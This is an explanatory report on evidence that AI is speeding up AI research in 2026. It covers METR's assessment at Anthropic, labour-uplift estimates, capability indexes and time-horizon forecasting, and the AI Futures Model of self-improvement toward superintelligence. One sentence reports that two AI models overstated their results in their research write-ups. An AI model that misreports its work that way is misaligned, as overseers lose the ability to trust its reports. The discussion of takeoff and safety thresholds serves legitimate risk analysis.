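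Mert Demirer, Leon Musolff and Liyuan Yang found that AI raised coding activity by up to 180% but software releases by only 30%, and downloads didn't increase to match (MIT Sloan, 2026, *AI boosts worker productivity — but does that translate to final outputs?*). Weak links could explain the gap between coding and releases. If coding took 36 hours of a 100-hour project and became 2.8 times faster while the other 64 hours stayed the same, the project would take 77 hours, and the programmer could finish 30% more projects. Downloads may be limited instead by how much new software users need.

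Adoption is slow in most businesses and in the economy as a whole, but not among individual users or the companies that build AI. Chan and colleagues cite Anthropic's report that AI's share of its approved code rose from a few percent to more than 80% in 16 months.

### Mathematics and the missing boom

AI's advances in mathematics have far exceeded any gains visible in the productivity figures. Mathematicians and AI proved the Riemann hypothesis in November 2026. On 2 December, Anthropic posted a five-page paper in which its model Claude settled the invariant subspace problem, a decades-old question about infinite-dimensional spaces. The blog Matemáticas y sus fronteras reported that computer proof checkers had accepted a formal version.

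These results have hardly any immediate economic value, and mathematicians are a tiny part of the workforce. Mathematics also suits AI unusually well. Chan and colleagues explain that recent progress in mathematics and coding has relied on models making many attempts and learning from quick, reliable checks. A biologist may have to wait weeks for an experiment's results, and a manager may never find out whether a different decision would have been better. The results therefore show that a very capable AI can exist in an economy that has barely changed, but they don't show that it could already do most people's jobs.

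Epoch AI's GATE model (2025) is an attempt to calculate how AI capability turns into economic output. It assumes that as companies train AI with more effective compute, AI can do a larger share of the economy's tasks. How much AI produces depends on how many chips are available to run it. The tasks are complements, so weak links limit output, as they do in Jones and Tonetti's model. But in its basic form, GATE includes no separate delay for a hospital to test a system or a law firm to reorganise around it. The economy benefits as soon as AI can do a task and has the chips to do it cheaply. The 2026 figures suggest that the benefits arrive more slowly than this, at least in the early years, so GATE's dates for rapid growth are probably too early for any given path of AI progress.

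In GATE, income from AI pays for more chips, a connection that much of the debate over adoption leaves out. Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI and Anthropic together had 15–20% of the world's working AI computing power at the end of 2025. OpenAI's computing power had been growing about fourfold a year, while the world's total roughly tripled in 2025. If the two companies started with 20% and grew fourfold a year while the world's total kept tripling, they would have about 40% after two and a half years and 80% within five. After that they could grow no faster than the world's supply.

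To keep quadrupling, the industry would then have to more than double its spending every year, from perhaps $1 trillion in 2027. Epoch AI thinks this would be feasible only if AI had begun to speed up economic growth dramatically. Slow adoption could therefore also slow the laboratories by limiting the money for new chips. An explosion driven by software alone would largely avoid this limit if it began before the money ran short and researchers could make do with the chips they already had.

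## How much AI already speeds up AI research

AI writes most of the code at the leading laboratories, but more code doesn't necessarily mean faster progress. To tell whether the feedback loop has started to matter, researchers need to measure how much faster the models are improving and work out how much of that speedup comes from AI. METR tried to do both at Anthropic in the autumn of 2026.

### Eleven weeks at Anthropic

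METR's researchers were at Anthropic between 12 August and 29 October, working about as many hours as two and a half full-time employees. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), the researchers held about fifteen interviews and reviewed internal data on benchmark scores, training compute, staff numbers and AI use. METR took no payment but used Anthropic's models for free.

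On 5 November, METR published its conclusion that Anthropic was probably improving its models about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. The estimate applies only to well-specified tasks, where success is clearly defined. METR added that it wouldn't be surprised if the true figure were closer to 1.3 or 3 times as fast.

The main public evidence comes from the AECI, Anthropic's internal version of the Epoch Capabilities Index. Since October 2025, AECI scores have risen 1.9 times as fast as before, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. That interval assumes one method of analysing the scores. With other methods, METR's estimates ranged from 1.1, which is hardly any acceleration, to 2.9.

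The estimate depends heavily on which models are included. In *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz (2026) says the unreleased models rule out a single jump, with Claude Mythos Preview in April 2026, on an otherwise unchanged trend. The public models alone could fit that pattern, he notes. Adding the most recent unreleased models raised the estimate from about 1.7, which Anthropic had published with one of its Haiku models, to 1.9.

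Including models from all developers lowers the figure to 1.4. Bot Mutiny reports two explanations that METR considered. Anthropic's earlier scores may have been too low, which would make the rise since then look steeper than it was and favour a figure near 1.4. Or Anthropic may tune its models to benchmarks less than its competitors do, in which case the competitors' scores would hide some real acceleration, favouring a figure near 1.9.

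Progress can also speed up without AI doing much of the research. Epoch AI found that the 2024 acceleration seemed to come from reasoning models, which developers train to work through a problem before answering. METR's comparison period begins at about the same time, so the 1.9 is relative to a pace that was already fast.

The jump with Mythos Preview may also have come from extra training compute. *Over Eight Months of Progress in Two* considers whether Anthropic used more compute than its trend would predict, in which case progress would slow again once compute returned to trend. It also considers whether Anthropic tunes its models to its own internal benchmarks, the opposite of METR's second explanation. A one-off jump now looks less likely, because scores on Anthropic's index kept climbing through the autumn.

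METR guesses, with substantial uncertainty, that AI is responsible for most of the current acceleration, perhaps 80%. If Anthropic is progressing 1.9 times as fast as it used to, this means AI accounts for about 0.7 of the extra 0.9, and without AI the company would be progressing about 1.2 times as fast as it used to. METR also thinks other causes probably contributed to the first part of the acceleration, in late 2025.

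### What Anthropic removed

Anthropic could redact anything non-public from METR's assessment, and it removed most of METR's best evidence to avoid helping competitors. METR kept the right to disclose that Anthropic had redacted material and whether METR's findings depended on that material. METR says it could also freely share its highest-level conclusions about risk.

The redactions barely weaken the public case that progress has sped up, because METR could publish the AECI results. They weaken the case that AI is the cause much more, because METR's reasons for thinking so are redacted, as Cotra (2026) notes in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*. Cotra works at METR but took no part in the assessment and hasn't seen the full version. Mowshowitz adds that METR found no bottleneck or strong diminishing returns that would keep progress from accelerating further, and that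 Anthropic redacted this analysis too. The cause and the bottlenecks matter more to the question of takeoff than last year's pace, and outsiders can't check METR's conclusions about either.

Mowshowitz thinks the public assessment contains only the part of a stronger case that METR was allowed to publish. He may be right, but METR was unsure how to interpret much of the redacted evidence, so the full version is unlikely to contain proof.

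In a public risk report in August, Anthropic wrote that AI had sped up its research considerably but had not yet doubled the pace. It was less sure in the private version, according to *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026). Its central estimate was just below a factor of two, which it thought was more likely too high than too low, but it also wrote that "it seems plausible we do exceed this factor of 2 overall". Using figures from the private version, METR calculated that one leading indicator implied an acceleration of 1.97. METR suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative to readers than "less than two".

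Benzinga (2026) reported that even in the public version, Anthropic said it had lowered its confidence because its most concrete tests had begun to saturate, meaning they no longer registered improvements. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed with Anthropic that the catastrophic risk from its July models was low, but found it plausible that those models had already crossed Anthropic's early-warning threshold.

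The factor of two matters because Anthropic's safety policy has a threshold for "dramatically accelerated progress due to AI". Cotra explains that overall progress must be twice as fast as the fastest sustained rate before AI contributed much to research, and automation must be a plausible cause. In its filing to go public, Anthropic told investors that it "may imminently meet" the threshold, but Cotra thinks METR's findings show that it already has. The estimate of 1.9, with an interval from 1.5 to 2.8, is too uncertain to show which of them is right, and the difference between 1.9 and 2 hardly matters for safety.

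### From double the progress to ten times the labour

Cotra argues that if AI has roughly doubled Anthropic's overall progress, it must have made the researchers themselves much more than twice as fast, because their labour is only one of several things that progress depends on. Her calculation has three steps.

Cotra assumes that training compute has kept growing at its old rate, so better algorithms must supply all of the extra growth in effective compute. Suppose algorithms used to supply 60% of that growth and larger training runs supplied 40%. For total growth to reach 200% of its old rate, algorithms must now supply 160%, about 2.7 times as much as before. Cotra puts the figure at 2.5 to 3, which corresponds to an earlier share of between two-thirds and a half. She widens this to 2 to 3 because the size of the acceleration and AI's part in it are both uncertain.

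Next, she assumes that finding better algorithms depends equally on labour and on computing power for experiments:

speed of algorithmic progress ∝ labour^0.5 × experiment compute^0.5

If the compute used for experiments follows its previous trend, the labour needed grows with the square of the speed-up, so making algorithms improve two to three times as fast takes four to nine times the labour.

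The table takes the 60% case and changes one assumption at a time.

| Assumption | Speed-up in algorithms | Labour uplift needed |
|---|---|---|
| No change | 2.67 | 7.1 |
| AI caused 80% of the acceleration | 2.33 | 5.4 |
| Overall progress is 1.4 times as fast, not 2 | 1.67 | 2.8 |
| Algorithms used to supply 80% of growth | 2.25 | 5.1 |
| Algorithms used to supply 40% of growth | 3.50 | 12.3 |
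| Labour has an exponent of 0.7 and compute 0.3 | 2.67 | 4.1 |
| Labour has an exponent of 0.4 and compute 0.6 | 2.67 | 11.6 |
| Experiment compute is twice its old trend | 2.67 | 3.6 |

The possibility in the last row is a serious one. Karthik Tadepalli, whose simulations of an intelligence explosion came out close to even, thinks that research compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration. If he is right, the labour uplift could be far below Cotra's figure, and METR's guess of 80% would probably also be too high.

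Finally, Cotra argues that faster progress uses up the easy improvements sooner, so sustaining it takes more and more labour. Anthropic's human workforce is growing at about its usual rate, so AI has to supply the rest. Cotra thinks that after several months the uplift may need to be about ten, though she calls this number very uncertain.

This step could change the answer more than any other. Suppose a company's total research effort used to double every year, just enough to keep progress steady as ideas got harder to find. If algorithms now improve 2.67 times as fast, effort has to double 2.67 times a year to sustain that pace. Ordinary growth supplies one of those doublings, so AI has to supply the other 1.67. Under Cotra's equal split between labour and compute, the uplift has to rise from 7.1 to about 13 after three months and about 23 after six.

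At the low end, if progress is 1.4 times as fast and AI caused 80% of the change, an uplift of about 2.4 would have been enough to begin with. Ten is a reasonable guess within a range of about two to more than twenty.

Cotra's formula also assumes an elasticity of substitution of 1 between labour and experiments. At 0.5, extra labour could at most double the speed of algorithmic progress, so the 2.67-fold speedup would be impossible. METR's findings are therefore some evidence against a very tight compute bottleneck, if METR is right about both the pace of progress and its cause. AI may also have loosened the bottleneck by helping researchers get more out of each experiment. But if overall progress is only 1.4 times as fast, a fivefold uplift could explain it even with an elasticity of 0.5.

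Cotra describes a tenfold uplift as if each researcher lived through ten days for every day that passed outside. This would usually speed up research more than having ten times the staff, since ten people rarely get ten times as much done as one. She doubts that Anthropic could have sped up its research this much by hiring, no matter how many people it added.

This claim would have been startling a few months earlier. Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* says that a fourfold uplift would mean Anthropic was indifferent between having its AI and having no AI but a technical staff who did four hours of work in every hour, which it considers very unlikely. Ryan Greenblatt, who helped Cotra with her calculation, had expected overall progress to speed up by only 1.15 to 1.3 times in 2026, according to Mowshowitz.

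### Why people misjudge their own speed-up

Cotra finds support for her figure in informal reports from Anthropic's staff, who say that internal models give them an uplift of about 12. The match is surprisingly close, as she says, but it is less reassuring because people are not good at judging how much AI helps them.

People can badly misjudge how much AI speeds up their work, as METR showed in a trial in early 2025. It recruited experienced open-source programmers and decided at random, for each task, whether they could use AI. The programmers thought afterwards that AI had made them about 20% faster, but their tasks took 19% longer with AI, with a confidence interval of 2% to 39%, as METR (2026) notes in its account of a later study. The trial did not test the tools of late 2026, which are far better. It still matters, though, that skilled people working on code they knew well were wrong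 even about whether AI was helping.

METR began the later study in 2025 but had trouble getting a usable estimate from it. It had cut the pay from $150 to $50 an hour, which probably changed who was willing to take part. Some of the programmers also ran several AI agents at once, so METR couldn't reliably tell how long each task had taken. The raw results suggested a speed-up, and METR thinks that programmers in early 2026 probably gained more from AI than those in the first trial, but it calls the data very weak evidence about how much more. A fair trial needs people who will work without AI when told to, and they become harder to find as AI becomes more useful.

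Even accurate measurements of time saved could misstate how much AI helps researchers. For a survey in May 2026, METR (2026) distinguished between gains in speed and gains in value. A researcher who used to make one chart of her results might now use AI to make twelve in the same time. By one measure she is working twelve times as fast, but she has gained very little if only one chart was worth having. People do more of whatever AI makes easy, including work they would once have skipped. A count of hours saved may also understate the gain by missing cases where AI lets someone do more valuable work.

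Surveys inside AI companies have further problems. METR (2026) reviewed one that Anthropic relied on in a February risk report and concluded that the survey provided little evidence about the overall risk. METR objected to the sample size, the framing and the coarseness of the questions, and cited its own research on how hard it is to get well-calibrated answers.

A few enthusiasts can also pull an average up. The LessWrong user wunan cites a survey of heavy users in which the median uplift was 2 but the mean was above 3, and suspects that the reports are inflated. The figure of 12 is hard to give much weight without knowing how many people it is based on or what they were asked.

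Counting code avoids asking people how they feel. Anthropic's engineers each merged about eight times as much code in the second quarter of 2026 as they used to, but Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* says this is "almost certainly an overstatement of the true productivity gain". In July, METR (2026) worked out what the increase might mean for research as a whole. If researchers used to spend half their time coding, and code output rises by a factor of 8, one standard economic formula gives:

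uplift = 8^0.5 ≈ 2.8

Other standard models also gave more than 2. METR's calculation assumes that a line of AI code is worth as much as a line of older code, and that AI helps only with coding.

By the same formula, an uplift of ten would require AI to multiply the output of all work other than coding, such as reading papers and choosing experiments, by about 12. That is possible if internal models have improved a great deal since the spring, but it is hard to believe without evidence. An uplift of three to five would require much smaller gains outside coding, and several rows of the table above show that it could still produce most or all of the acceleration.

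The assumption about code quality could be wrong too. METR (2025) had an AI agent attempt some of the tasks from its 2025 trial, and the agent's code often passed every automatic test but very rarely passed human review. Models have improved since. According to Anthropic figures reported by Tom's Hardware, Claude succeeded on 76% of the company's hardest and least-specified coding tasks in May 2026, up 50 percentage points in six months. On a test of making training code run faster, Claude Opus 4 achieved a threefold speed-up in May 2025, and Mythos Preview achieved a speed-up of about 52-fold in April 2026.

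These gains are very large, but faster code is easy to score, unlike a research direction. In *Measuring AI R&D Automation*, Chan, Padarath and colleagues (2026) warn that benchmarks may not reflect how much of the real work AI has taken over. They propose tracking automation and its effects directly, including whether it speeds up capabilities research more than safety research.

### Can AI do the research by itself?

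Two studies from 2026 gave AI agents a research problem to solve on their own. In October, Epoch AI's *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* tested whether models could invent a training method as good as one that human researchers had recently found. GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Fable 5 hadn't seen the human method. After thousands of dollars' worth of experiments, GPT-5.6 Sol had achieved 15% of the human method's gain and Claude Fable 5 only 2%. Both models also overstated their results in their write-ups. Two newer models did better without fully solving the task, but they already knew of the human method, so their scores are weaker evidence of whether they could have invented it.

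Kirgis and colleagues (2026), in *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, had AI agents try to answer the central questions of two good unpublished papers. Each paper's own authors graded the result. This avoids the weaknesses of earlier tests, which either used narrow tasks with checkable answers or sent AI-written papers to overworked and inconsistent peer reviewers. The agents did all the engineering, but the authors rejected both of the agents' papers.

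Two papers and one training method are a small sample, and authors who have spent months on a question might judge an approach unlike their own harshly. Still, the agents failed in similar ways in both studies. They could build and run experiments without help, but they couldn't turn them into a result that a good researcher would accept.

Neither study contradicts METR. An agent that does all the engineering but has poor judgement is nearly useless by itself, but very valuable to a scientist who tells it what to try next. Anthropic's researchers could therefore get a large uplift from models that could not replace them. The studies are better evidence about how close the laboratories are to full automation, which is when the condition that r must exceed 1 applies. They suggest that the models were still some way off in mid-2026. They also count against the highest estimates of uplift, because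 AI that is weak at choosing and interpreting experiments would be unlikely to speed up that part of the work tenfold.

### Google's steady trend

Google DeepMind reached a very different conclusion about itself. Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (October 2026) found that "there is no significant end-to-end acceleration of AI R&D", although AI has begun to automate some components of the work while humans remain involved. According to Decrypt, the laboratory's internal capability index had been rising at a steady rate. Gemini 4 Argon scored above the trend, but Google attributed this to more compute and organisational investment.

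A laboratory can evidently double its use of AI for coding within half a year without its models improving any faster. The News International's *Google DeepMind chief credits AI betterment for faster Gemini releases* (2026) reports that AI wrote more than 75% of the laboratory's production code. The share of code changes with heavy AI involvement rose from about 44% in April to 91% in September, but about 88% of changes still needed repeated guidance or contributions from a person.

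In an interview published on 29 November, Google DeepMind's chief, Koray Kavukcuoglu, called recursive self-improvement a major factor in the lab's recent progress. The News International links this to a faster launch schedule. Google released four Gemini 4 models between 13 October and 18 November.

His remark can be reconciled with the October report. If ideas keep getting harder to find, a laboratory needs more research effort each year to maintain its pace, and AI could be supplying much of that effort. AI would then be a major factor in progress that isn't accelerating. A run of releases is weak evidence for or against acceleration, because a company chooses when to launch. Progress may have accelerated since the report, but a few weeks is a short time for that, and Alphabet's plan to spend nearly $205 billion on infrastructure this year could also explain any recent gains. The report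 deserves more weight than a remark in an interview because it rests on measurements.

The contrast between Google and Anthropic is harder to explain away because both companies used the same kind of evidence, an internal index of capability over time. Google's index rose steadily, while Anthropic's rose about twice as fast as before. Both results could be right if Anthropic has automated more of its research or is better at using what it has automated. But the indexes differ, and one may give more weight to the skills that improved most in the past year. An outside group with access could test this by running the same benchmarks on both companies' unreleased models.

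## Forecasting by extending measured trends

Google and Anthropic each judged their own progress by plotting a capability score against time. Forecasters use similar charts to predict when AI will be able to do a given kind of work, fitting a line to past scores and extending it. This method requires a good measure and some reason to expect the line to continue, but not a theory of why AI improves. Most of these forecasts use METR's time horizons or the Epoch Capabilities Index.

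### How METR measures a time horizon

METR's main task set since January 2026 has 228 tasks, mostly in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity. A typical task is to write a function or train a classifier, and a program checks the answer. METR pays skilled professionals to attempt most of the tasks, usually with the same instructions as the AI, and times them. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* defines a task's length as the geometric mean of the times taken in successful attempts. If one person finishes a task in one hour and another in four, it counts as a two-hour task.

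METR then runs each model six times on every task. Models succeed less often on tasks that take people longer, and METR fits a logistic curve to this decline:

ln(p / (1 − p)) = a − b log₂ t

Here p is the model's chance of success on a task that takes a person t minutes. A better model has a higher a, and b measures how quickly its success rate falls as tasks get longer. The 50% time horizon is the value of t at which p is one-half. The left-hand side is then zero, so log₂ t = a/b. If a is 4.8 and b is 0.6, log₂ t is 8 and the horizon is 256 minutes, a little over four hours. For an 80% chance of success, the left-hand side is 1.39, and the same model's horizon is 52 minutes.

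The four hours in a four-hour horizon are the time a person would need for the task, and the AI usually finishes several times faster. The even chance of success applies to four-hour tasks as a group, and the odds on a single task can be much higher or lower. When METR put GPT-5's horizon at 2 hours 17 minutes, the model always succeeded on about a third of the tasks that took people between 90 minutes and three hours, always failed on another third, and had mixed results on the rest.

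### From a doubling time to a date

In March 2025, METR reported that the time horizon of the best models had been doubling about every seven months since 2019. That August, Greenblatt (2025), in *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)*, calculated a doubling time of about 135 days for 2025, compared with 185 days for 2024. METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026) revised the tasks and found a doubling time of 131 days since 2023 and 89 days since 2024. The old tasks had given 165 and 109 days, so changing the tasks alone shortened both estimates by about a fifth.

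The latest value comes from METR's November 2026 update. *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026) cites a report that models such as GPT-6 Astra can finish tasks that take a person about a working week, and that the doubling time is about 3.6 months.

Suppose we want to know when AI will complete half of all tasks that take a person a working year, or about 2,000 hours. The horizon would have to grow 50-fold from 40 hours in November 2026, which takes 5.64 doublings. At seven months per doubling, that would take 39 months, until early 2030. At four months per doubling, it would take 23 months, until October 2028. The two dates are nearly a year and a half apart, and the gap would be larger for a more distant milestone.

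An error in the starting value matters less. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) reanalysed METR's data to allow for uncertainty in how long the tasks take people. A systematic error as large as the differences between individual people would change every horizon by a factor of 2.3, which would move our date by about five months if horizons double every four months. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version of the analysis. But if METR gave its harder tasks to stronger people, the long tasks are longer than they appear, and horizons have been growing faster than METR estimates. ErnestScribbler couldn't test this without more data.

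The larger risk is that the doubling time will change. An exponential curve fitted METR's data up to March 2025 much better than a straight line or a hyperbola, which reaches infinity at a finite date. Some people still expect horizons to grow faster than exponentially, because an AI that can plan and correct its mistakes over several weeks may need few new skills to work for several months. One software developer replied that junior programmers who manage multi-week projects well don't automatically become good at guiding a project for years.

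The data can't yet show whether the doubling time is constant or shrinking, and the two curves look much alike in their early years. If the next doubling takes four months and each later one takes 10% less time than the last, the horizon reaches a working year in about 18 months, instead of 23 with a constant four-month doubling time. The same shrinking pattern reaches infinity after 40 months, about when a horizon that doubles every seven months reaches one working year.

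One forecast of this kind has already been tested. In January 2026 the best measured horizon was about five hours, and Cotra calculated that the long-run trend would reach somewhat less than 20 hours by the end of the year. She raised her median to 24 hours in case the recent, faster trend was real, with an 80th percentile of about 40 hours. METR soon estimated Claude Opus 4.6 at about 12 hours, and by March, in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (2026), she considered her forecast much too conservative. The working-week horizon that Faisal reports is right at her 80th percentile, though METR measured it on a different set of tasks. The long-run trend predicted 2026 poorly, and the faster recent trend predicted it better.

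### How the Epoch Capabilities Index works

Time horizons come from one organisation's tasks. The ECI draws on many benchmarks, 37 of them as of spring 2026, and has to put models on one scale even if they took different tests. It assumes that a model's score on a benchmark follows this formula:

score = 1 / (1 + e^(−k(C − D)))

C is the model's capability, D is the benchmark's difficulty, and k is how sharply the benchmark separates strong models from weak ones. A model whose capability equals the difficulty scores 50%. If k is 1, a model that scores 88% is two units above the benchmark's difficulty and one that scores 27% is one unit below it, so the two models are three units apart. Epoch AI's software searches for the values of C, D and k that best fit all the scores together. Two models that share no benchmark can still be compared through other models that share benchmarks with each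 of them.

The unit size and zero point of Epoch AI's scale are arbitrary. Lewis notes that Epoch AI first gave GPT-5 a score of 2.7. It now sets GPT-5 at 150 and Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130. The table compares Epoch AI's scores with METR's time horizons.

| Model | Release | 50% time horizon | ECI |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | March 2023 | 3.5 minutes | 125.8 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | February 2025 | 1 hour | 141.6 |
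| o3 | April 2025 | 2 hours | 146.8 |
| GPT-5 | August 2025 | 3.6 hours | 150.0 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | November 2025 | 5.3 hours | 149.9 |

Each doubling of the time horizon has coincided with a gain of roughly four ECI points. Epoch AI estimated in September 2026 that the best ECI score had been rising by about 14 points a year since September 2024. At that rate, the time horizon would double about every three and a half months, which is close to METR's latest figure.

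Epoch AI dates the 90% acceleration in the ECI to April 2024. Over the previous year, the best score had risen only from 125.8 for GPT-4 to 127.3 for GPT-4 Turbo. By December 2024, OpenAI's reasoning model o1 had reached 142.3. The acceleration is probably real, but its exact size and date are less certain than they look, because GPT-4's score has an uncertainty interval from 115 to 133.

In its November 2026 newsletter, Epoch AI gave Claude Fable 5.2 a record score of 174, ahead of GPT-6 Astra's 169. Days later, GPT-6.2 Astra roughly tied the record. Gemini 3 Pro had held the record a year earlier with 154, and the trend of 14 points a year would have raised it to 168. By this rough estimate, the two newest models are about five months ahead of the trend. They come from different companies, so luck is a less likely explanation than it would be for a single model.

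### Claude Mythos Preview, a jump or noise?

Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview on 7 April 2026, two months after it released Claude Opus 4.6. Opus 4.6 had scored about 153 on Anthropic's AECI, and Mythos Preview scored about 161. Scores on the index had been rising by less than 16 points a year, and at that rate a gain of about eight points would have taken more than six months.

The estimated speedup depended on when the faster trend was assumed to begin. Anthropic estimated that progress had become 1.86 times as fast if the trend changed with Opus 4.5 in November 2025, and 4.28 times as fast if it changed with Opus 4.6. The second estimate depended almost entirely on one new model.

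Benjamin Todd, in *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?*, considered four explanations:

- The result was a fluke, or Anthropic was catching up after a period behind its rivals.
- Anthropic had increased training compute by an unusual amount, which it couldn't keep doing. Mythos Preview cost about five times as much to use, which suggested a much larger model.
- AI was learning general skills for long tasks, so the faster progress would continue.
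- AI was already speeding up Anthropic's research about threefold.

Todd found the first two most plausible. He thought AI's help to researchers was too small to support the fourth, since it would have raised the overall pace by a factor of only about 1.2. Outsiders had also converted Anthropic's score to the public ECI and found Mythos Preview roughly on the industry's trend. But the conversion started from Anthropic's data, so it was not an independent measurement.

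Todd used the usual relationship between the AECI and METR's time horizons to predict a horizon of about 40 hours for Mythos Preview, although METR's longest task took only 30. Taken literally, the 4.28-fold estimate instead implies that two months brought nearly nine months of progress. At three months per doubling, that would raise Opus 4.6's 12-hour horizon to 87 hours. METR added an early version of Mythos Preview to its chart in May but warned that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable, so the result could not show whether 40 or 87 hours was closer.

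The next model, Claude Opus 4.7, was only weak evidence for the sceptics. It came out nine days after the Mythos announcement and scored one point above the old AECI trend, compared with nearly six points for Mythos Preview. But Opus 4.7 was less capable than Mythos Preview, so its score did not show how fast the frontier was moving.

The autumn models were much more informative. If Mythos Preview had been a single jump, followed by progress at the old rate, Anthropic's best score would have reached about 170 by November, but its best internal model scored 186.3. Unreleased models are some months ahead of released ones, and a change in how Anthropic calculates the index could explain some of the gap, but the gap equals a year of progress at the old rate. METR's finding that AECI scores have risen about twice as fast since October 2025 also fits a lasting change better than a single jump.

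Mythos Preview was probably an early sign of a faster trend, even if extra compute contributed to it. Nobody could have known this from one model in April. Recognizing it took about half a year of later results, which is a long delay if an intelligence explosion would be as quick as Chan and colleagues estimate.

### When the hard tasks run out

METR can locate a model's 50% point only if it has tasks both shorter and longer than that point. When a model solves nearly everything, the data barely limit how high the point could be. Only 31 of the 228 tasks take people eight hours or more, and METR had measured human times for just five of those and used estimates for the rest.

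The interval for Opus 4.6 ran from 5.3 to 66 hours, a span of more than three and a half doublings, so the model could have been slightly behind the trend or a year ahead of it. METR's David Rein called the result "extremely noisy", according to the newsletter Understanding AI.

Adding long tasks narrows the uncertainty. When METR went from 14 long tasks to 31, the upper limit for Opus 4.5 fell from 4.4 times the central estimate to 2.3 times. But timing people on long tasks takes a lot of work. If four people each attempted fifty 40-hour tasks, they would need 8,000 hours in total, or four years of full-time work for one person.

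METR's curve also has a problem with short tasks, because it assumes that every doubling of a task's length makes it harder for AI by the same amount. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Nguyen and Fithian, 2026) instead estimates the relationship from the data, and finds that difficulty hardly rises between 2 and 30 minutes, then climbs steadily. Going from 3 minutes to 30 was therefore much easier for AI than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold gains. The best models passed through most of the 2-to-30-minute range in 2024, which may explain part of the acceleration that year. It can't explain the rapid growth since then, because horizons were already well beyond 30 minutes.

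METR warned in November that AI's research skills are becoming harder to measure. Its update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), added much longer tasks and more open-ended ones. Two of the new tasks required judgement. In one, models designed tests of AI, and METR's staff considered none of them useful. In the other, models scored philosophical arguments and did worse than people, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). Sayash Kapoor welcomed the broader tests and wasn't surprised by the results.

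These failures matter for the forecast because an AI could reach a time horizon of one working year on tasks that a program can check and still need a person to decide which year-long project is worth doing.

### Tidy tasks and real work

METR's tasks are self-contained, with clear instructions and a definite test of success. A two-hour task is one that would take two hours for a new hire, not for someone who already knows the project. AI agents did worse on messier tasks.

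Inside AI companies, the gap between extrapolated time horizons and performance at real work may be very large. In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Naam (2026) used ECI scores to extrapolate METR's 80% horizons, then compared them with OpenAI and Google data on how well the AI systems used by their own staff did at real work. For the same models, the extrapolated horizons were 33 times as long as those based on OpenAI's data and 41 times as long as those based on Google's. The central estimate from OpenAI's data is about 12 minutes.

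Part of this gap comes from the 80% standard, because some real requests are impossible to complete as written. If 15% are impossible, an AI has to succeed on 94% of the others to reach 80% overall. Naam's long horizons are also extrapolations, not measurements. Even so, a gap of more than thirtyfold is hard to dismiss, and it fits METR's own warnings.

How the gap between benchmark and real-work horizons affects forecasts depends on whether it is growing. A constant 33-fold gap is about five doublings, so with a four-month doubling time AI would reach each horizon on real work about 20 months later than on the benchmark. That would delay a takeoff without slowing it. Naam argues that the gap is widening, because OpenAI's internal horizon grew much more slowly between June and October than the extrapolations did. If that continues, the benchmark trend overstates both the level and the speed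 of progress. Five months of data from one company can't establish this, but more companies could help test it by publishing the same figures.

### What counts as sudden

In the table above, the ECI rose by less than a fifth from GPT-4 to GPT-5, while the time horizon grew about 60-fold. On linear axes, the ECI looks like steady progress and the time horizon looks like explosive growth. Lewis argues that the two plots are essentially the same picture with a different vertical axis, and that neither axis measures capability itself.

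Hardly anyone believes that AI improved more between Opus 4.5 and Opus 4.6 than it had from the beginning of AI to Opus 4.5. But treating hours of time horizon as units of ability implies this, because Opus 4.5 had a horizon of about five hours and Opus 4.6 one of about twelve. Taking the logarithm gives a more plausible picture, but it assumes that going from one minute to two is the same improvement as going from one year to two.

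The ECI has a similar weakness. Its formula makes a rise from 27% to 50% on a benchmark worth one unit and a rise from 50% to 88% worth two. Lewis points out that other formulas fit the scores about as well and would space the models differently. He considers this a minor problem for the overall trend. A bigger problem is that people design new benchmarks to tell current models apart. If AI progress were slowing but each new benchmark covered a narrower range of ability than the last, models would still climb from low scores to high ones at a steady pace. The ECI can correct for this only if the relationship between ability and score has the same basic shape on every benchmark, which Lewis doubts.

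He therefore thinks the acceleration of 2024 might appear in both the ECI and the time horizons because the two share a measurement flaw. That is possible, but the timing is a reason to think the acceleration was real, since it coincided with reasoning models, which changed how companies trained AI. His argument is strongest against claims about the shape of the curve, such as that progress is "exponential" or "sudden", because the same progress can look gradual on a different scale.

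Some comparisons don't depend on the scale used to measure AI capability. If one company's model reaches a certain score in March and a rival's reaches it in October, the rival is seven months behind on those tests. Whether an AI can finish a particular project without help doesn't depend on the scale either. Forecasts of such events may still be wrong, but anyone will be able to check them.

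## Forecasting with models, scenarios and expert judgement

Extending a trend can predict when AI will reach a given score, but it ignores the possibility that AI will change the trend by speeding up AI research. The AI Futures Project, which published *AI 2027*, includes that feedback in a computer model and revises its forecasts every few months. Other forecasters ask large groups of people instead. In 2026, the two approaches' forecasts for roughly human-level AI were about twenty years apart.

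### How the AI Futures Model works

The AI Futures Project divides the path to superintelligence into three stages. The first ends with an Automated Coder, an AI so good at coding that a leading company would rather lay off its human programmers than stop using AI for coding. The second ends with a Superhuman AI Researcher, which the company would choose over a team of the world's best human researchers working without AI. In the third, AI improves itself, first into a Top-Expert-Dominating AI, which is at least as good as the best human experts at virtually all cognitive tasks, and then into a superintelligence.

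The main inputs are the company's computing power, its human staff, the share of coding that AI can do and the quality of AI's research taste. In each simulated run, these determine how fast software improves. Better software raises effective compute, which makes AI better at coding and at choosing experiments, and that speeds up software progress further. The forecasters give each uncertain input a range, and the computer draws new values from those ranges for each run. Some ranges come from data, but the group calls the rest "intuitive guesses".

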